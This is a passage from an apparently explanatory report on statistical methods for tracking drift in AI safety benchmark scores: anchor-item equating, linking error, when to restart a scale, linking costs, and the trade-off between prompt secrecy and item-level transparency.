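The 95% interval runs from −0.39 to −0.11, so the verdict is "drift". The frozen models and the rerun agree closely, so a faulty link is an unlikely explanation. The interval also extends past −0.3, which means the team can't rule out a fall larger than its limit. If the team had kept the leaked anchors, the interval would have run from about −0.27 to 0.09 and the verdict would have been "no detectable drift".

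The team publishes this conversion, which comes from matching the expected scores on the two forms:

| Raw score on the autumn form | Equated score on the spring form |
|---|---|
| 75% | 82.4% |
| 80% | 86.2% |
| 81.7% (the autumn snapshot) | 87.5% |
| 85% | 89.8% |
| 90% | 93.3% |

The raw score fell by 8.1 points and the equated score by 2.3, so most of the raw fall came from harder prompts.

With the same errors, a measured fall of 0.05 would instead have given an interval from −0.19 to 0.09 and a verdict of "no detectable drift". With only five sound templates, the linking error would have been 0.16, and a measured fall of 0.25 would have had an interval from −0.57 to 0.07. The verdict would then have been "cannot tell", but the team could still have decided from the rerun of the spring snapshot, which doesn't depend on the anchors.

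### When to start a new scale

Sometimes the team should stop converting scores and start over, such as when what the test measures changes. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), for example, adds 21 risks from recent regulations to an older benchmark, many of them about security, such as the theft of model weights, or about synthetic media. Anchor items from the old benchmark can't represent risks it didn't cover. The team can continue the old scale for the old risks and start a separate one for the new ones, but a combined score has to start over. The team should also start over if it moves from single messages to long conversations, or if it changes the scoring rule and can't rescore its old answers.

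Having too few sound anchors is another reason. The team can calculate the minimum number from its own limit. Suppose it wants an 80% chance of concluding "no detectable drift" when nothing has changed. With a limit of 0.3, the standard error of the change must be at most 0.093. In the worked refresh, that allows a linking error of up to 0.079, which takes about 20 independent templates. Most of the anchors also need to be sound, or the team can't tell from screening which ones to keep.

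The team should also stop if the results of its linking methods differ by more than the change it cares about. If the anchors had given a B of 0.45 and the frozen models 0.05, the estimated fall would have been 0.25 by one method and 0.65 by the other. Averaging the two estimates would hide the discrepancy. The team should report "cannot tell" for that release and, if it can't find the cause of the discrepancy, start a new scale with the next form.

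For the first round of a new scale, the team should run the latest snapshot and the panel on both the last old form and the first new one. It can then show both results side by side and mark a break in the trend, which shouldn't count as a pass. The team must set these rules in advance, because a developer will be most tempted to start a new scale when the old one shows a decline.

### What it costs

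Linking takes far more computation than testing the product. In the worked refresh, testing the product took 8,000 responses, from 20 runs of the 400-prompt form. If each panel model answered every prompt ten times, the 40 current models produced 200,000 responses and the ten frozen ones another 40,000. Rerunning the spring snapshot took only 8,000 responses. A developer that keeps its old snapshots and only needs to compare each release with the one before can reasonably skip the common scale.

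Anchors also take up places on the test that could go to prompts about new threats. For a small team this is a substantial loss, since 100 anchors made up a fifth of the prompts each current panel model answered. The loss would be smaller for AILuminate. At the earlier estimate of 71 anchors per scale to detect a fall of 0.1 logits, 12 separate hazard scales would need 852 anchors, or about 7% of the official set.

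Keeping prompts secret slows leakage. MLCommons cites a rating under BenchRisk, a framework for assessing benchmarks, in which AILuminate scored 75 out of 100 for longevity, compared with a median of 5 across 26 benchmarks. But secrecy also prevents developers from seeing which official prompts they failed, and outsiders from checking whether a prompt is flawed or the judge is wrong. It can also limit which models a benchmark covers. Maple and colleagues left out closed-weight models partly because they couldn't control who kept the prompts, which excluded many of the most widely used chatbots.

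*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues the opposite, that evaluators should publish results for every item. A team can meet much of that demand without publishing live prompts by releasing each model's result on each prompt under a code number, with the prompt's hazard category, difficulty and status as an anchor. Outsiders could then repeat the screening and the link. They still couldn't judge the prompts' quality, so the team would also need to show the text to a few independent auditors and publish prompts in full after retiring them. Publishing retired prompts doesn't spoil later checks of the scale, as long as those checks use frozen models that finished training before the release.
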